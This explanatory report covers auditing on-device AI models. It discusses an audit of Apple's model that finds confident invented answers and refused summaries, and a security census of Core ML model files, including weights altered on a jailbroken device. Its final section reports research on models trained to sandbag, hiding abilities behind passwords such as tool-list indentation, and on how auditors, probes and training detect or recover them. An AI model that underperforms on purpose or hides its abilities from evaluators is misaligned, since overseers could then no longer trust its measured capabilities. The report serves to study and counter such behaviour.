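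Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of macOS they used. Their audit appeared before Apple released version 27, so they probably tested one of the two models from version 26, but it is unclear which. This matters most for the refusals, because version 26.4 also changed the guardrails.

### Questions, comparison models and grading

The audit used four sets of items:

| Items | Purpose |
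|---|---|
| 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU | To compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy |
| 110 questions that assume something false, plus 150 answerable ones | To see whether the model invents an answer or objects |
| 310 emails, news items and technical texts to summarise | To count refusals and unfaithful summaries |
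| Further questions from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | To look for warning signs of a wrong answer |

The researchers gave the same items to three open models of similar size: Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's Ministral 3B. These ran on a hosted service, not on the laptop.

A fixed program did most of the grading. The model had to state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, and 80 or more counted as confident. For a factual question, the program checked whether the answer matched the reference answer, ignoring trivial differences in format. For a false-premise question, it searched the reply for phrases that declined to answer or challenged the assumption. If it found none and the model had given a confident answer, it recorded the answer as invented. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether the summaries were faithful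 to the originals.

### Invented answers and refused summaries

| | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers to factual questions | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Confident inventions on false premises | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Refusals of harmless texts | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faithful summaries | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model confidently invented an answer to 76 of the 110 false-premise questions. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 77%, but even 60% is more than twice Gemma's result. A general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain the high rate, because the model refused 57 of the 310 harmless texts. It declined only about one of the 150 answerable questions.

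Apple offers developers a more permissive guardrail setting for transforming text. Switching it on changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts, so the refusals may have come from the model itself or from a filter that the setting does not affect.

The high score for faithful summaries seems to leave out refusals, since it matches 218 faithful summaries out of the 253 texts that the model agreed to summarise. If refusals are counted as failures, as an app's developer might count them, the score falls to about 70%, which is worse than Gemma's and Llama's.

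On the factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8, although fewer than a third of its answers matched the reference. An app could still use these numbers if they were at least slightly higher for correct answers. The researchers tested this with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.47, so an app would gain nothing by hiding answers below a certain confidence.

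The error rate of Apple's model may be partly due to the languages of the questions, their format or the strict matching, which could have lowered every model's results. Apple's 2-bit model scored 64.4% on MMLU, and Gemma, which had a similar MMLU score, did nearly as badly in the audit. Llama's smaller share of confident errors may also partly reflect lower stated confidence rather than greater knowledge.

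### What a user can see

A confident error does less harm if it looks suspicious. Pandey and colleagues tested whether such errors look different from correct answers, using 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence, 858 of them correct and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features of each answer that a user or developer could observe, including length, readability, hedging words such as "probably", specific details and stated confidence.

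They first compared the correct and wrong answers on each feature separately. Stated confidence differed most, but the difference was tiny. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, one kind would have the higher confidence only about 5 percentage points more often than the other.

The researchers then trained two classifiers to predict from all 15 features together whether an answer was correct. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Pandey and colleagues had set 0.60 as the minimum for a filter to be even marginally useful, and a statistical test confirmed that both classifiers fell short of it. The researchers describe the result as equivalent to chance, although both classifiers did slightly better than chance.

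This part of the audit contains two inconsistencies. The 2,161 wrong answers include 108 fabricated responses to false premises, although the earlier result implies 76. The researchers also write that the errors of Apple's model were harder to detect than those of any comparison model, but their score for Gemma, 0.54, is lower than both of Apple's. Neither changes the main finding, and the second suggests that the problem is not unique to Apple.

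The test covers only how an answer looks. Someone who knows the subject may still spot a mistake, but the researchers did not test this with people. Short factual answers also give few clues that they are wrong, whereas a wrong step in a long explanation or a program that crashes might be easier to notice.

### Asking five times

The researchers next looked for a warning sign that a developer could compute. Hedging in the model's reasoning was almost useless. Reply length was uninformative on TriviaQA but moderately informative on the maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.68. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked better on both, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79.

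The idea is that a model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while one that is making something up may say something different each time. Suppose a quiz app asks for the name of Marie Curie's third daughter. She had only two, Irène and Ève. The check would work like this:

1. The app sends the question five times, each time in a fresh conversation. It sets the model to choose its words with some randomness, since otherwise it could get the same reply five times.
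2. It extracts the final answer from each reply, so that "Hélène" and "Her name was Hélène" count as the same answer. The five answers might be Hélène, Sophie, Hélène, Jeanne and Marie.
3. It finds the most common answer and its share of the total. Here that is Hélène, with two out of five.
4. It compares this share with a threshold that the developer has chosen using practice questions. If the threshold is four out of five, Hélène fails.
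5. The app tells the user that it doesn't know, or passes the question to a larger model.

If the app had asked for the elder daughter and received "Irène" five times, it would have shown the answer.

On 76 false-premise questions, the check reduced confidently invented answers from 57 to 2. It also made the app answer far fewer ordinary questions. Of 103 factual questions, the model alone got 44 right and gave confident wrong answers to the other 59. With the check, the app answered only 29 (28.2%) and got 24 right. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. The app showed 54 fewer wrong answers, but also 20 fewer right ones.

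This reluctance makes the false-premise result less impressive than it looks, because an app that never answered would also never invent anything. Pandey and colleagues' main results do not include the natural comparison, which is how often the check would have withheld answers to the 150 answerable control questions.

The check also takes about five times as much computation, so it drains the battery faster. If one answer takes two seconds, five in a row take ten, although a device may be able to process several together. A developer can limit the extra computation by using the check only for questions where a mistake would matter, such as one about a medicine dose. A developer can also lower the threshold, which gives more answers but reduces accuracy.

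The check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Five of the 29 answers that passed were wrong. A common misconception could easily pass if it appeared often enough in the model's training data.

### Limits of the audit

The comparison with other models is the least reliable part of the audit, because Apple's model and the others ran on different systems. Two other studies suggest that hardware alone makes little difference. *Nexus* (2026) ran the same weights of a small Qwen model on a phone and on a server. The two runs agreed on 171 of 180 items, with 70 correct on the phone and 73 on the server. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared a Mac with a small computer board on 2,000 questions, using identical 4-bit files. One model's score differed by a single question and another's by one percentage point. These differences are far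 too small to explain the 43-point gap between Apple's model and Gemma on false premises.

Besides running on different hardware, Apple's system included Apple's guardrails, and most of the tests used guided generation, in which the framework forces the answer into a form the developer has defined. A form with fields for the answer and the confidence may leave the model less room to respond that the question makes no sense. Pandey and colleagues could have tested this by asking the 110 false-premise questions again without the form. They did rerun the three comparison models with more randomness, which changed those models' rates by at most 3.5 points, and Apple's model was still the worst on confident errors and inventions.

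The automated grading could also have affected the results. A second model agreed with 88% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements of the summaries, but no person checked them. Apple's lead over Gemma in faithfulness was only 4.9 points, so a different judge might have reversed it. The program graded replies to the false-premise questions by looking for phrases on a list, so it could have counted a reply that corrected the assumption in unusual words as an invention.

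Apple has since replaced the model, so the rates may be out of date. The researchers released their questions and code, so an auditor can run the same test on AFM 3 Core or Core Advanced. The `variant` property will identify the model, which avoids at least one gap in the original records.

Apple could fairly object that much of the audit tests general knowledge, since it told developers in 2025 that the model was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". That advice helps developers decide what to build, but it doesn't protect users of an app whose developer ignored it. The objection also doesn't apply to the refused summaries, because Apple lists summarising among the model's strengths.

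### Other tests of the shipped model

The non-profit group AI Forensics had tested Apple's model for social bias six months earlier. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), published on February 12, reports on summaries that the group generated through the same framework. Apple released 26.4 to the public only in March, so the group most likely used the first version of the model.

The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a test using 200 news stories, each written in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. Apple's model summarised every version ten times. The 8,000 summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

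A second test used more than 70,000 short texts, each mentioning two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 texts about other social groups, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. For example, when one of two clients had tested positive for an unnamed condition, it attributed the result to the gay client. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B invented connections in 6% of cases, so a model doesn't need to be larger to make this error less often.

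These results are better evidence about other companies' apps than about the summaries on people's lock screens, because AI Forensics tested the general model through its own app, without whatever Apple's notification feature may add. AppleInsider suggests the same, though The Decoder presents the results as a flaw in the lock-screen summaries. AI Forensics acknowledges that its texts were artificial and that real notifications may be less ambiguous.

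AI Forensics generated ten summaries of each story to estimate how often the model mentioned ethnicity, whereas the August audit used repeated sampling to decide which answers to trust. The five-answer check might fail on these texts because a model that links "she" to the nurse every time is consistent.

Both audits mostly measured errors. *fmbench*, a developer's set of 52 small tasks for Apple's model, comes closer to measuring abilities. The developer ran it with the `fm` command but did not state the system version or the model variant. The model chose the right tool in all 14 tool-selection tasks. It did worse at arithmetic, getting two problems right and two wrong. In one, it answered 66.67 instead of 53.31. A guardrail blocked a fifth problem, apparently a harmless sum about mugs.

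### From reliability to capability

An auditor could test capabilities through the same interface and reuse much of the code, but would need to change the tasks and scoring. The August audit contains no programming, persuasion or planning tasks. A low score on quiz questions shows that the model has memorised few facts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could write a convincing message from supplied facts.

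The tasks should also become steadily harder, so that the results show where the model starts to fail. *fmbench* does this for one skill. Its developer had the model fill in a single tool request with more and more fields. The request was valid at every size tested from 5 to 75 fields, and invalid at 100. Each size was tried only once, so this estimate of the limit is very rough, but it is more informative than a score of 14 out of 14 on easy tasks.

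Auditors need to try several prompts because the wording of one can hide an ability. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested Apple's larger server model on MMLU. It scored noticeably below Apple's published results when shown five solved examples before each question, but between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures when asked to reason step by step. Prompting could affect the on-device model's scores in the same way. Pandey and colleagues found that guided generation suppressed that model's reasoning, so an auditor measuring its best performance at maths should let it write freely and extract the answer afterwards.

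Tools can make up for a weakness in the model. The model that got two sums wrong in *fmbench* was good at choosing tools, so it might solve the same problems with a calculator. The auditor should try each task with and without the tools that an app could attach. Adding tools can also cause new failures. *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly* compared two iPhones and reported that AFM 3 Core made up to 22 tool calls in one run, while Core Advanced never made more than two. After the developer's validation step, 75.1% of Core's outputs passed, against 91.0% of Core Advanced's. A capability report should therefore include the limit on calls and the instructions that came with the tools.

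The five-answer check looks for agreement to judge whether users can rely on an answer, but one success in repeated attempts may be enough to show what a caller could achieve. If the model writes a working program in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An agreement check might reject all ten programs because no two are alike.

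The higher figure matters only if the caller can recognise a success. A script can run each program against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but someone who asks ten times for a historical date has no such test. The auditor should report the success rates for one attempt and for ten, and state how the caller would identify a correct result.

A refused summary was a product failure in the August audit, but in a capability test the auditor should reword the request and try again, because a guardrail may have stopped a model that could do the task. If every wording fails, the auditor can report that the prompts and tools tested did not elicit the ability through the public interface, though the weights may still contain abilities that prompts do not reveal.

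## Reading the model files inside Apple's operating systems

An auditor can also bypass the interface and examine the model files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) is a security analysis of the files for Core ML, Apple's older framework for running machine-learning models on its devices. The researchers collected 1,137 model files, model folders and loose data files, which they call "artifacts". Most belong to small models that do one job, such as predicting when a battery will finish charging. The collection did not include Apple's main language model, which apps call through the Foundation Models framework.

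### Collecting the files

Apple distributes each operating system as an image, a file containing everything it installs on a new or restored device. The researchers downloaded images for the iPhone, iPad, Apple TV and Mac, mostly from version 26, plus one of iOS 12.5.8 for much older iPhones. They opened the images on a computer and searched for every path containing "mlmodel", part of the usual Core ML file extensions.

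The researchers also searched two devices already running iOS. An iPhone X with iOS 16.7 supplied 30 artifacts. The other, a virtual iPhone simulated on a computer, ran iOS 26.1. They had jailbroken it, removing Apple's restrictions to get full access to the system. It supplied 463 artifacts, more than any other source, partly because it also held models that Apple delivers after installation.

The total of 1,137 counts a model once for each platform that has a copy, so the number of different models is much lower. On the virtual iPhone alone, the researchers found 320 model files, counting each file once.

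### Formats and conversion

Ninety-eight of the artifacts were `.mlmodel` files, which each contain a model's structure, its weights and a description of its inputs and outputs. Apple's Python package coremltools can open these files. Another 909 artifacts were `.mlmodelc` bundles, the folders that Apple's compiler makes from such files for a device to run. Apple does not document the bundles' format, and no public program converts them back to `.mlmodel`. The remaining 130 were loose files of weights and other data.

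Apple's desktop tools refuse compiled bundles because they lack a manifest, a list of contents that an iPhone does not need. The researchers wrote software to get around this and tried it on 855 bundles:

1. The software reads the bundle and extracts the weights and the model's program. Newer Core ML models have a program in MIL (Model Intermediate Language), a text format that lists the model's computations.
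2. It rewrites the program to suit the desktop tools, for example by renaming operations, and saves it with the weights as an `.mlpackage`, Apple's modern format for distributing Core ML models.
3. It loads each package in a separate process and requests a prediction, so that one crash does not stop the whole run.

| Outcome | Bundles |
|---|---|
| Converted, loaded and made a prediction | 155 |
| No MIL program, but worked in Apple's native runtime | 566 |
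| No MIL program, and failed in the native runtime | 123 |
| Loaded but failed to make a prediction | 4 |
| Crashed the compiler | 7 |

The method needs a MIL program, which only 166 of the bundles had. It worked on 155 of those, which is 93% of them and 18% of all the bundles. The 11 failures were all copies of three models. One of the three recognises hand gestures, and an ordinary program also crashed when it tried to load this model on an iPad.

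The 566 bundles that worked in the native runtime did not need conversion. But the researchers' main behavioural tests covered only 221 models, including the 155 conversions, so they never tested most of the 566. They also ran the converted models on a Mac and assumed that an iPhone would give the same answers.

### What the files reveal

File names and folders usually indicate a model's purpose. On the virtual iPhone, the largest groups were for voice functions (32 models), ranking Spotlight search results (27), power management (22) and analysing sounds (17). Models in smaller groups sort text messages, categorise mail and suggest people to contact. The researchers could not assign 54 of the 320 models to any group.

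The artifacts also use every version of the Core ML format from 1 to 9. Version 1 is still the most common, with 351 artifacts, so an auditor's software has to handle old formats even on a new phone. Every bundle with a MIL program carries an internal build identifier from Apple, which can help an auditor tell whether Apple has rebuilt a model between two releases. However, a new build may contain the same model. Three bundles on the Apple TV differed from the iPhone's only in this identifier.

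The researchers could read the weights of many models without a key. Their scanner sampled up to 64 KiB from each weights file and interpreted it as ordinary 32-bit numbers. A file passed if at least 95% of the numbers were valid and they were not wildly spread out. By this and similar checks, 368 of the 1,137 artifacts had readable weights. The 32-bit check identified 281 weights files totaling 370 MiB, but 43 of them passed only on samples in which every number was the same, which could be padding. Without those files, the total falls to 177 MiB. The scanner may also have missed readable weights outside its samples.

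Apple often uses the same file on several platforms. All 22 `.mlmodel` files in the iPad image were identical to the iPhone's. On the Apple TV, 86 of the 102 artifacts had a counterpart elsewhere, although 33 of those matches were based only on descriptive data. If two devices have identical weights, an auditor may need only a few checks on the second, mainly to see whether its runtime behaves differently.

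Eleven bundles, all copies of three models, have a setting that lets software retrain them on the device. One model predicts whether someone will use a widget, so retraining could adapt it to that person's habits. Apple has allowed for such training, but the setting is not evidence that any took place. The researchers found that the system's update process never changes the copies Apple ships.

### Three delivery routes

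A model can reach an Apple device in three ways:

- **In the system image.** These models change only when the operating system does.
- **As a trial asset.** Apple can deliver different variants of a model separately from the system and compare how they perform.
- **As an on-demand asset.** The device downloads the model when it needs it and stores it outside the protected part of the disk that holds the system.

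An auditor who reads only the system image will miss models that arrive by the other two routes. On a Mac running macOS 26.5, the researchers found 102 Core ML bundles in the folder for on-demand assets, which they did not include in the total of 1,137.

The image may also contain only part of a model. The text-message filter for Brazilian Portuguese needs an embedding, which turns words into numbers and is downloaded on demand. On the virtual iPhone, the filter would not load at first because the embedding was missing, but it worked in a later session after the embedding had arrived.

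Settings can also arrive separately. The virtual iPhone had a file named `trialThreshold_USEN.plist`, which set the US English filter's threshold for labeling a message as promotional at 0.85. If Apple raised it to 0.95, the filter would label fewer advertisements as promotional, even with the same weights. An auditor who recorded only the system version and the weights couldn't explain the change.

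### The missing language model

The study does not list Apple's language model. The closest match in the collection is an 18 MiB model that completes program code on the Mac.

The file sizes also make it very unlikely that the language model was there under another name. The version 26 model's 2-bit weights take up roughly 750 MB, by the figures in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The 687 weights files in the census total about 800 MB, but almost half of that is ordinary 32-bit numbers, which leaves about 410 MB for everything else.

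A Mac owner had found the language model a year earlier while trying to free up disk space. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), a question on Apple's support forum, the owner listed a 1.5 GB file with "LANGUAGE_INSTRUCT_3B" in its name. The file was in the folder for on-demand assets, along with a second large file called `model.hwx`. Neither path contains "mlmodel", so the researchers' search would have missed both files even on a device that had them.

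The 1.5 GB file is a cryptex, a disk image that the operating system loads as an addition to itself. Apple delivers much of Apple Intelligence this way, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025). The site's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) adds that Macs load these extra cryptexes only if AI is enabled. In *Foundation Model Framework*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reported an error about missing model assets, and the first advice was to check that Apple Intelligence was on. An auditor should therefore switch on Apple Intelligence and wait for the downloads to finish before making an inventory.

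The census therefore gives no evidence about whether outsiders can read the language model's weights. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* recounts that in 2024 a Reddit user found readable files with what looked like prompts in the language model's asset folder. Such files may show what Apple's features use the model for, but not what else the model can do.

Apple's adapter toolkit for version 26 offers better access because its copy of the base model runs in Python, which probably lets an auditor examine the weights and internal states. The toolkit also contains a "draft model", a smaller version of the base model that speeds up text generation. An inventory should list the draft model separately because it has its own weights.

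Apple has since introduced a newer framework, Core AI, which makes a census of Core ML files less complete. In Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), an engineer described it as "the inference framework powering on-device Apple Intelligence". Core AI uses a new file format, `.aimodel`. Apple's *Core AI* documentation still directs developers to Core ML for decision trees and similar models, so a search of version 27 for Core ML files alone might still find the battery predictors but miss newer neural networks.

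Core AI also makes devices harder to compare. Before a model runs, the framework prepares it for the specific device and system version, so two phones may have different prepared files even if they started with the same model. An auditor would need to compare the original `.aimodel` files instead. Developers can open such a file in Apple's Xcode to see its size, operations, inputs and outputs. If Apple's own model files open the same way, auditors could get this information without writing a converter.

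### Why auditors have to run the model

For most models in the census, the description of inputs and outputs sets narrow limits on what they can do. A filter that returns only "promotional" or "transactional" cannot write a phishing email, whatever its weights are. For a language model, which returns text, the description rules out very little.

A patient person could work out by hand what some of the small models do. Several of the battery predictors are sets of decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple comparisons. The smallest of those on the Mac has 840 nodes. A language model combines billions of weights to choose each word, so the practical way to test whether it can write a working program is to ask it for one and run the result.

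Reading the files can give the wrong impression even of a small model. The text-message filters for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese have the same nine-layer design, and their descriptions differ only in the choice of embedding, so a reader could not predict from them how differently the filters perform. On a test of 20 messages, the Indian English filter got every one right and the Brazilian Portuguese filter got 55%.

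The reason for the gap is uncertain. The researchers suspect a problem with the Brazilian filter's embedding, which would also explain why it labelled about 95% of messages as transactional in a larger set of tests. They do not say what language the 20 messages were in. If they were in English, a Portuguese filter might well do badly, although an older Brazilian filter scored 85%.

A model's name can be misleading. The "SMS filters" apparently look for advertising, although someone might expect from the name that they catch scams. The researchers wrote ten phishing messages, and the filters labelled eight or nine of them as transactional, the category that also covers orders and reminders. The researchers did not test whether such messages would reach a user's inbox.

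Sometimes a recovered model lacks a part needed to run normally. The US English filter accepts arrays of numbers instead of text, and the researchers never found the software that turns messages into those arrays. They replaced it with a random but fixed set of numbers for each character, so their results for this filter describe a configuration that no iPhone uses. An auditor could have the same problem with a language model recovered without the right tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), adapters or instructions.

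Readable weights are still useful because an auditor can use them to run the model without the vendor's filter, record its internal states or train it further.

### Altered weights and Apple's response

The researchers also tested whether a system would run a model after someone had altered its weights. On the jailbroken virtual iPhone, they changed 16 bytes in the 208-byte weights file of a model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent ones. The model's answer switched for seven of eight test inputs. They also altered the widget model, which then predicted for every test input that the person would use the widget. The system ran both models without detecting the changes. The researchers did not observe any iPhone feature acting on the altered predictions, and they restored the files afterwards.

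An ordinary iPhone would normally prevent this. According to Apple's *Signed system volume security*, the system computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, whenever it reads data from the part of the disk that holds the operating system, and withholds the data if the hash does not match the expected value. iPhone users cannot turn this check off.

The researchers had suspended the signed volume's protection, which they could do only because the device was jailbroken. Their finding of "zero runtime integrity verification" means that they found no other check once this protection was off, so it does not mean that an ordinary iPhone would run altered system models. The protection does not cover on-demand assets, which are outside the signed volume, and the researchers did not test whether Apple protects those in another way.

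The researchers did not report this experiment to Apple because they reasoned that an attacker would already need full control of the device. They did report the crash in the hand-gesture model and two cases in which files exposed internal Apple identifiers or storage locations. Apple reproduced the crash but replied that "it only crashes your own application process". It declined all three reports, saying that none crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed.

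The experiment is a good reason for capability auditors to save a hash of the weights with every set of test results, because a model's weights can change while its name and version stay the same. The hash should cover only the weights file, since a new build identifier would change the hash of the whole bundle.

### Encryption and AISeal

The researchers found no encryption in any of the Core ML weight formats that their software recognised. Apple does let other companies encrypt the models in their apps, as its *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains. In a 2020 conference talk, Apple said that such a model stays encrypted on disk and that Core ML decrypts it only in memory. The operating system fetches the key when the app first loads the model.

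This kind of encryption prevents an auditor from reading the model file, but not necessarily from testing the model. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, could not obtain the key to an encrypted app model, but could still send the model his own inputs through the running app and receive its predictions. An auditor with this access could measure how well the model does a task, but could not compare its weights before and after an update.

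On October 7, 2026, Google announced AISeal, a stronger form of isolation for Android (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). AISeal is a protected virtual machine that runs on the phone separately from Android. Google designed it to keep personal data private even if an attacker takes over Android completely. The isolation depends on pKVM, a layer of software beneath both systems. Google says pKVM has achieved SESIP Level 5, a security certification, but the certification covers the isolation and not the abilities of any model inside.

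AISeal can hold a database of the user's messages and appointments, and AI agents that use that database. Google also intends to run language models in AISeal through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that runs Gemini Nano. The October announcement therefore did not change how an auditor could inspect Gemini Nano at the time.

If Google moves Gemini Nano into AISeal, even an auditor with full control of Android might be unable to record the model's internal states. Chrome users, by contrast, can inspect the weights in their computer's memory. The auditor might still be able to copy the weights file, depending on where Google stored it and whether it was encrypted. Ang and Jiang write about protecting personal data and do not mention access for outside auditors.

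Android is becoming more open about a different protected area, the Private Compute Core, which handles features such as Live Caption and Smart Reply. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that a test version of Android 17 lets users log the data that leaves this area and download the log. The detailed log covers up to 12 hours. It could help with a privacy audit but would be of little use in a capability audit.

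AISeal could also make it harder to find the cause of a mistake. In Google's example, an assistant looks up and summarises the user's appointments, and only the final answer leaves the virtual machine. If the summary omits a dentist's appointment, an outsider cannot see whether the database failed to return it or the model left it out. An auditor could investigate by changing one appointment at a time in a test calendar and asking for a new summary after each change.

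## Experiments with hidden abilities

A test can miss an ability without the auditor noticing, because nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities to check against. Researchers have studied this problem by training models to hide a known ability, then measuring how much of it different tests recover.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it did not. For programming, they worked as follows:

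1. They collected good solutions from a strong model based on DeepSeek 7B, and bad ones from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.
2. They trained DeepSeek to write the good kind of solution when the password appeared before and after the problem, and the bad kind when it was missing.
3. They then took the position of an auditor who does not know the password, and trained the locked model a little further on correct solutions by GPT-4.
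4. They tested it on new problems without the password and compared the result with its score when it had the password.

The score with the password shows how much there is to recover, which an ordinary auditor never knows.

| Task | Problems | Recovery after training on correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Nearly complete, with most of it often coming from a single example |
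| Maths | 12,500 | Nearly complete, with most of it often coming from a single example |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Nearly complete, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | 3,726 | Well short of complete |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

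The examples also had to be good. Locked models given solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama itself but scored lower than they did with the password, however many examples they received. An auditor who can't write good solutions may therefore underestimate a more capable model.

Sometimes an auditor has no correct examples but can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this situation. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers and repeated this 50 times. These methods recovered most of the ability to write and criticise programs. They did worse at maths, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to reward.

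The researchers used tiny models of 18 million parameters to test whether locks are easy to undo only because they are added late in training. They locked some of the models from the very start. These models also unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as the models locked later.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also tried to recover abilities from password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a few examples worked in those experiments too, as did training the models to stop refusing requests.

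### Why prompting gives a lower bound

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt it was given, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that asks for a translation in the style of a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the ability.

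A good result from a reasonable prompt shows that the model has the ability, but a model that does badly may still have an ability that the prompt did not bring out. If an auditor tries 50 prompts, the best of them can at most equal the best possible prompt, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The auditor should confirm that prompt on new questions, since the highest of 50 scores may be partly due to luck.

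Further training can raise this lower bound because it changes the weights instead of searching for the right prompt. A password-locked DeepSeek model has learned to answer programming problems well with the password and badly without it. Training on a correct answer without the password makes good answers to ordinary prompts more likely, and the model already has the ability to solve the problems. This would explain why one example can be enough.

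The higher score is still a lower bound. Better examples or more training might raise it again, and tools can add abilities that neither method measures.

### The UK auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that all their locked models had a hidden ability. An auditor doesn't know whether a shipped model has one. The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, therefore ran a game to test auditors in this position. One team prepared five models, and a team of auditors had to work out which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. Each team had three or four people.

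| Model | What the first team had done | Hid an ability? | Auditors' estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless it saw a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained Llama 3.3 70B to do badly at security puzzles that required tools | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Trained a model to switch languages now and then | No | 91% | 49% |
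| Baobab | Trained a model to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Added layers that did nothing to the 8-billion-parameter Llama | No | 95% | 95% |

The estimates are the auditors' probabilities that a model was sandbagging. They classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, which allowed 160 hours of work. In the second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got Cedar and Maple right but changed their minds about Oak. The estimates probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required firm answers to win.

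The auditors tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. This misled them, because the models without hidden abilities often improved as much as Cedar did. Reading the answers did not help either, because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a real small model. The auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

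Yew had no hidden abilities, but the auditors suspected that it did because they expected a larger model to perform better. Their mistake shows that judging a model by its number of parameters can mislead.

Oak's "password" was the indentation of the tool list. It solved more puzzles when the list was indented with two spaces instead of the usual four. On a phone or laptop, the runtime usually formats such lists, so an auditor who used only the public interface might never see both formats.

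Training on a single correct example worked much better, raising Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak improved by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its puzzle scores, whereas an example from almost any task helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered nothing, unlike in the earlier studies.

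Taylor and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to look for signs of deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* (2026) reports similar problems in its review of the field: probes vary from model to model and have trouble recognising new types of deception.

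Other researchers have recovered abilities by changing a model's internal state as it runs. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports tests of this method, called grafting, on 48 models deliberately made to underperform. Changing a single layer was often enough to recover the hidden ability. A recovery score of 0.7 counted as a success, and the median was at least 0.85 for every type of model tested. But with one type of lock on the ability, only three of five Mistral 7B models passed.

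These experiments do not show that any shipped model hides abilities on purpose. They used models that were larger than most of those on phones and had deliberately planted weaknesses. A weakness with another cause could be harder to remove by training. But a model trained mainly to summarise text could also have abilities that plain prompts do not bring out.

### Recovering an ability or teaching a new one

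Training improved Oak's score by 35 points, but its password improved it by only 13, so recovering the ability that the password unlocks can't explain the whole gain. The training must also have taught Oak something new or brought out an ability that the password did not.

Tic-tac-toe also provided a clear case of teaching. After training on one example game, most of the models won or drew almost every game. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example.

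An auditor can use several controls to separate the two effects:

- **New facts.** Suppose a model's score on 200 chemistry questions rises from 30% to 60% after training on 20 others. If the 20 examples do not contain the 200 answers, and no simple rule connects them, the model must already have known many of those answers.
- **A comparison model.** The auditor gives the same training to a model with no known hidden ability. Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a 10-point gain would be weak evidence that another model had been hiding something.
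- **Poor examples.** Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from the weak model. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain may not come from the correct answers at all.
- **Learning speed.** *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training models to match medical terms with their catalogue numbers. The models learned a pair sooner if they already partly knew it. Fast learning is therefore a clue that the knowledge was there, though some new facts may simply be easy to learn.

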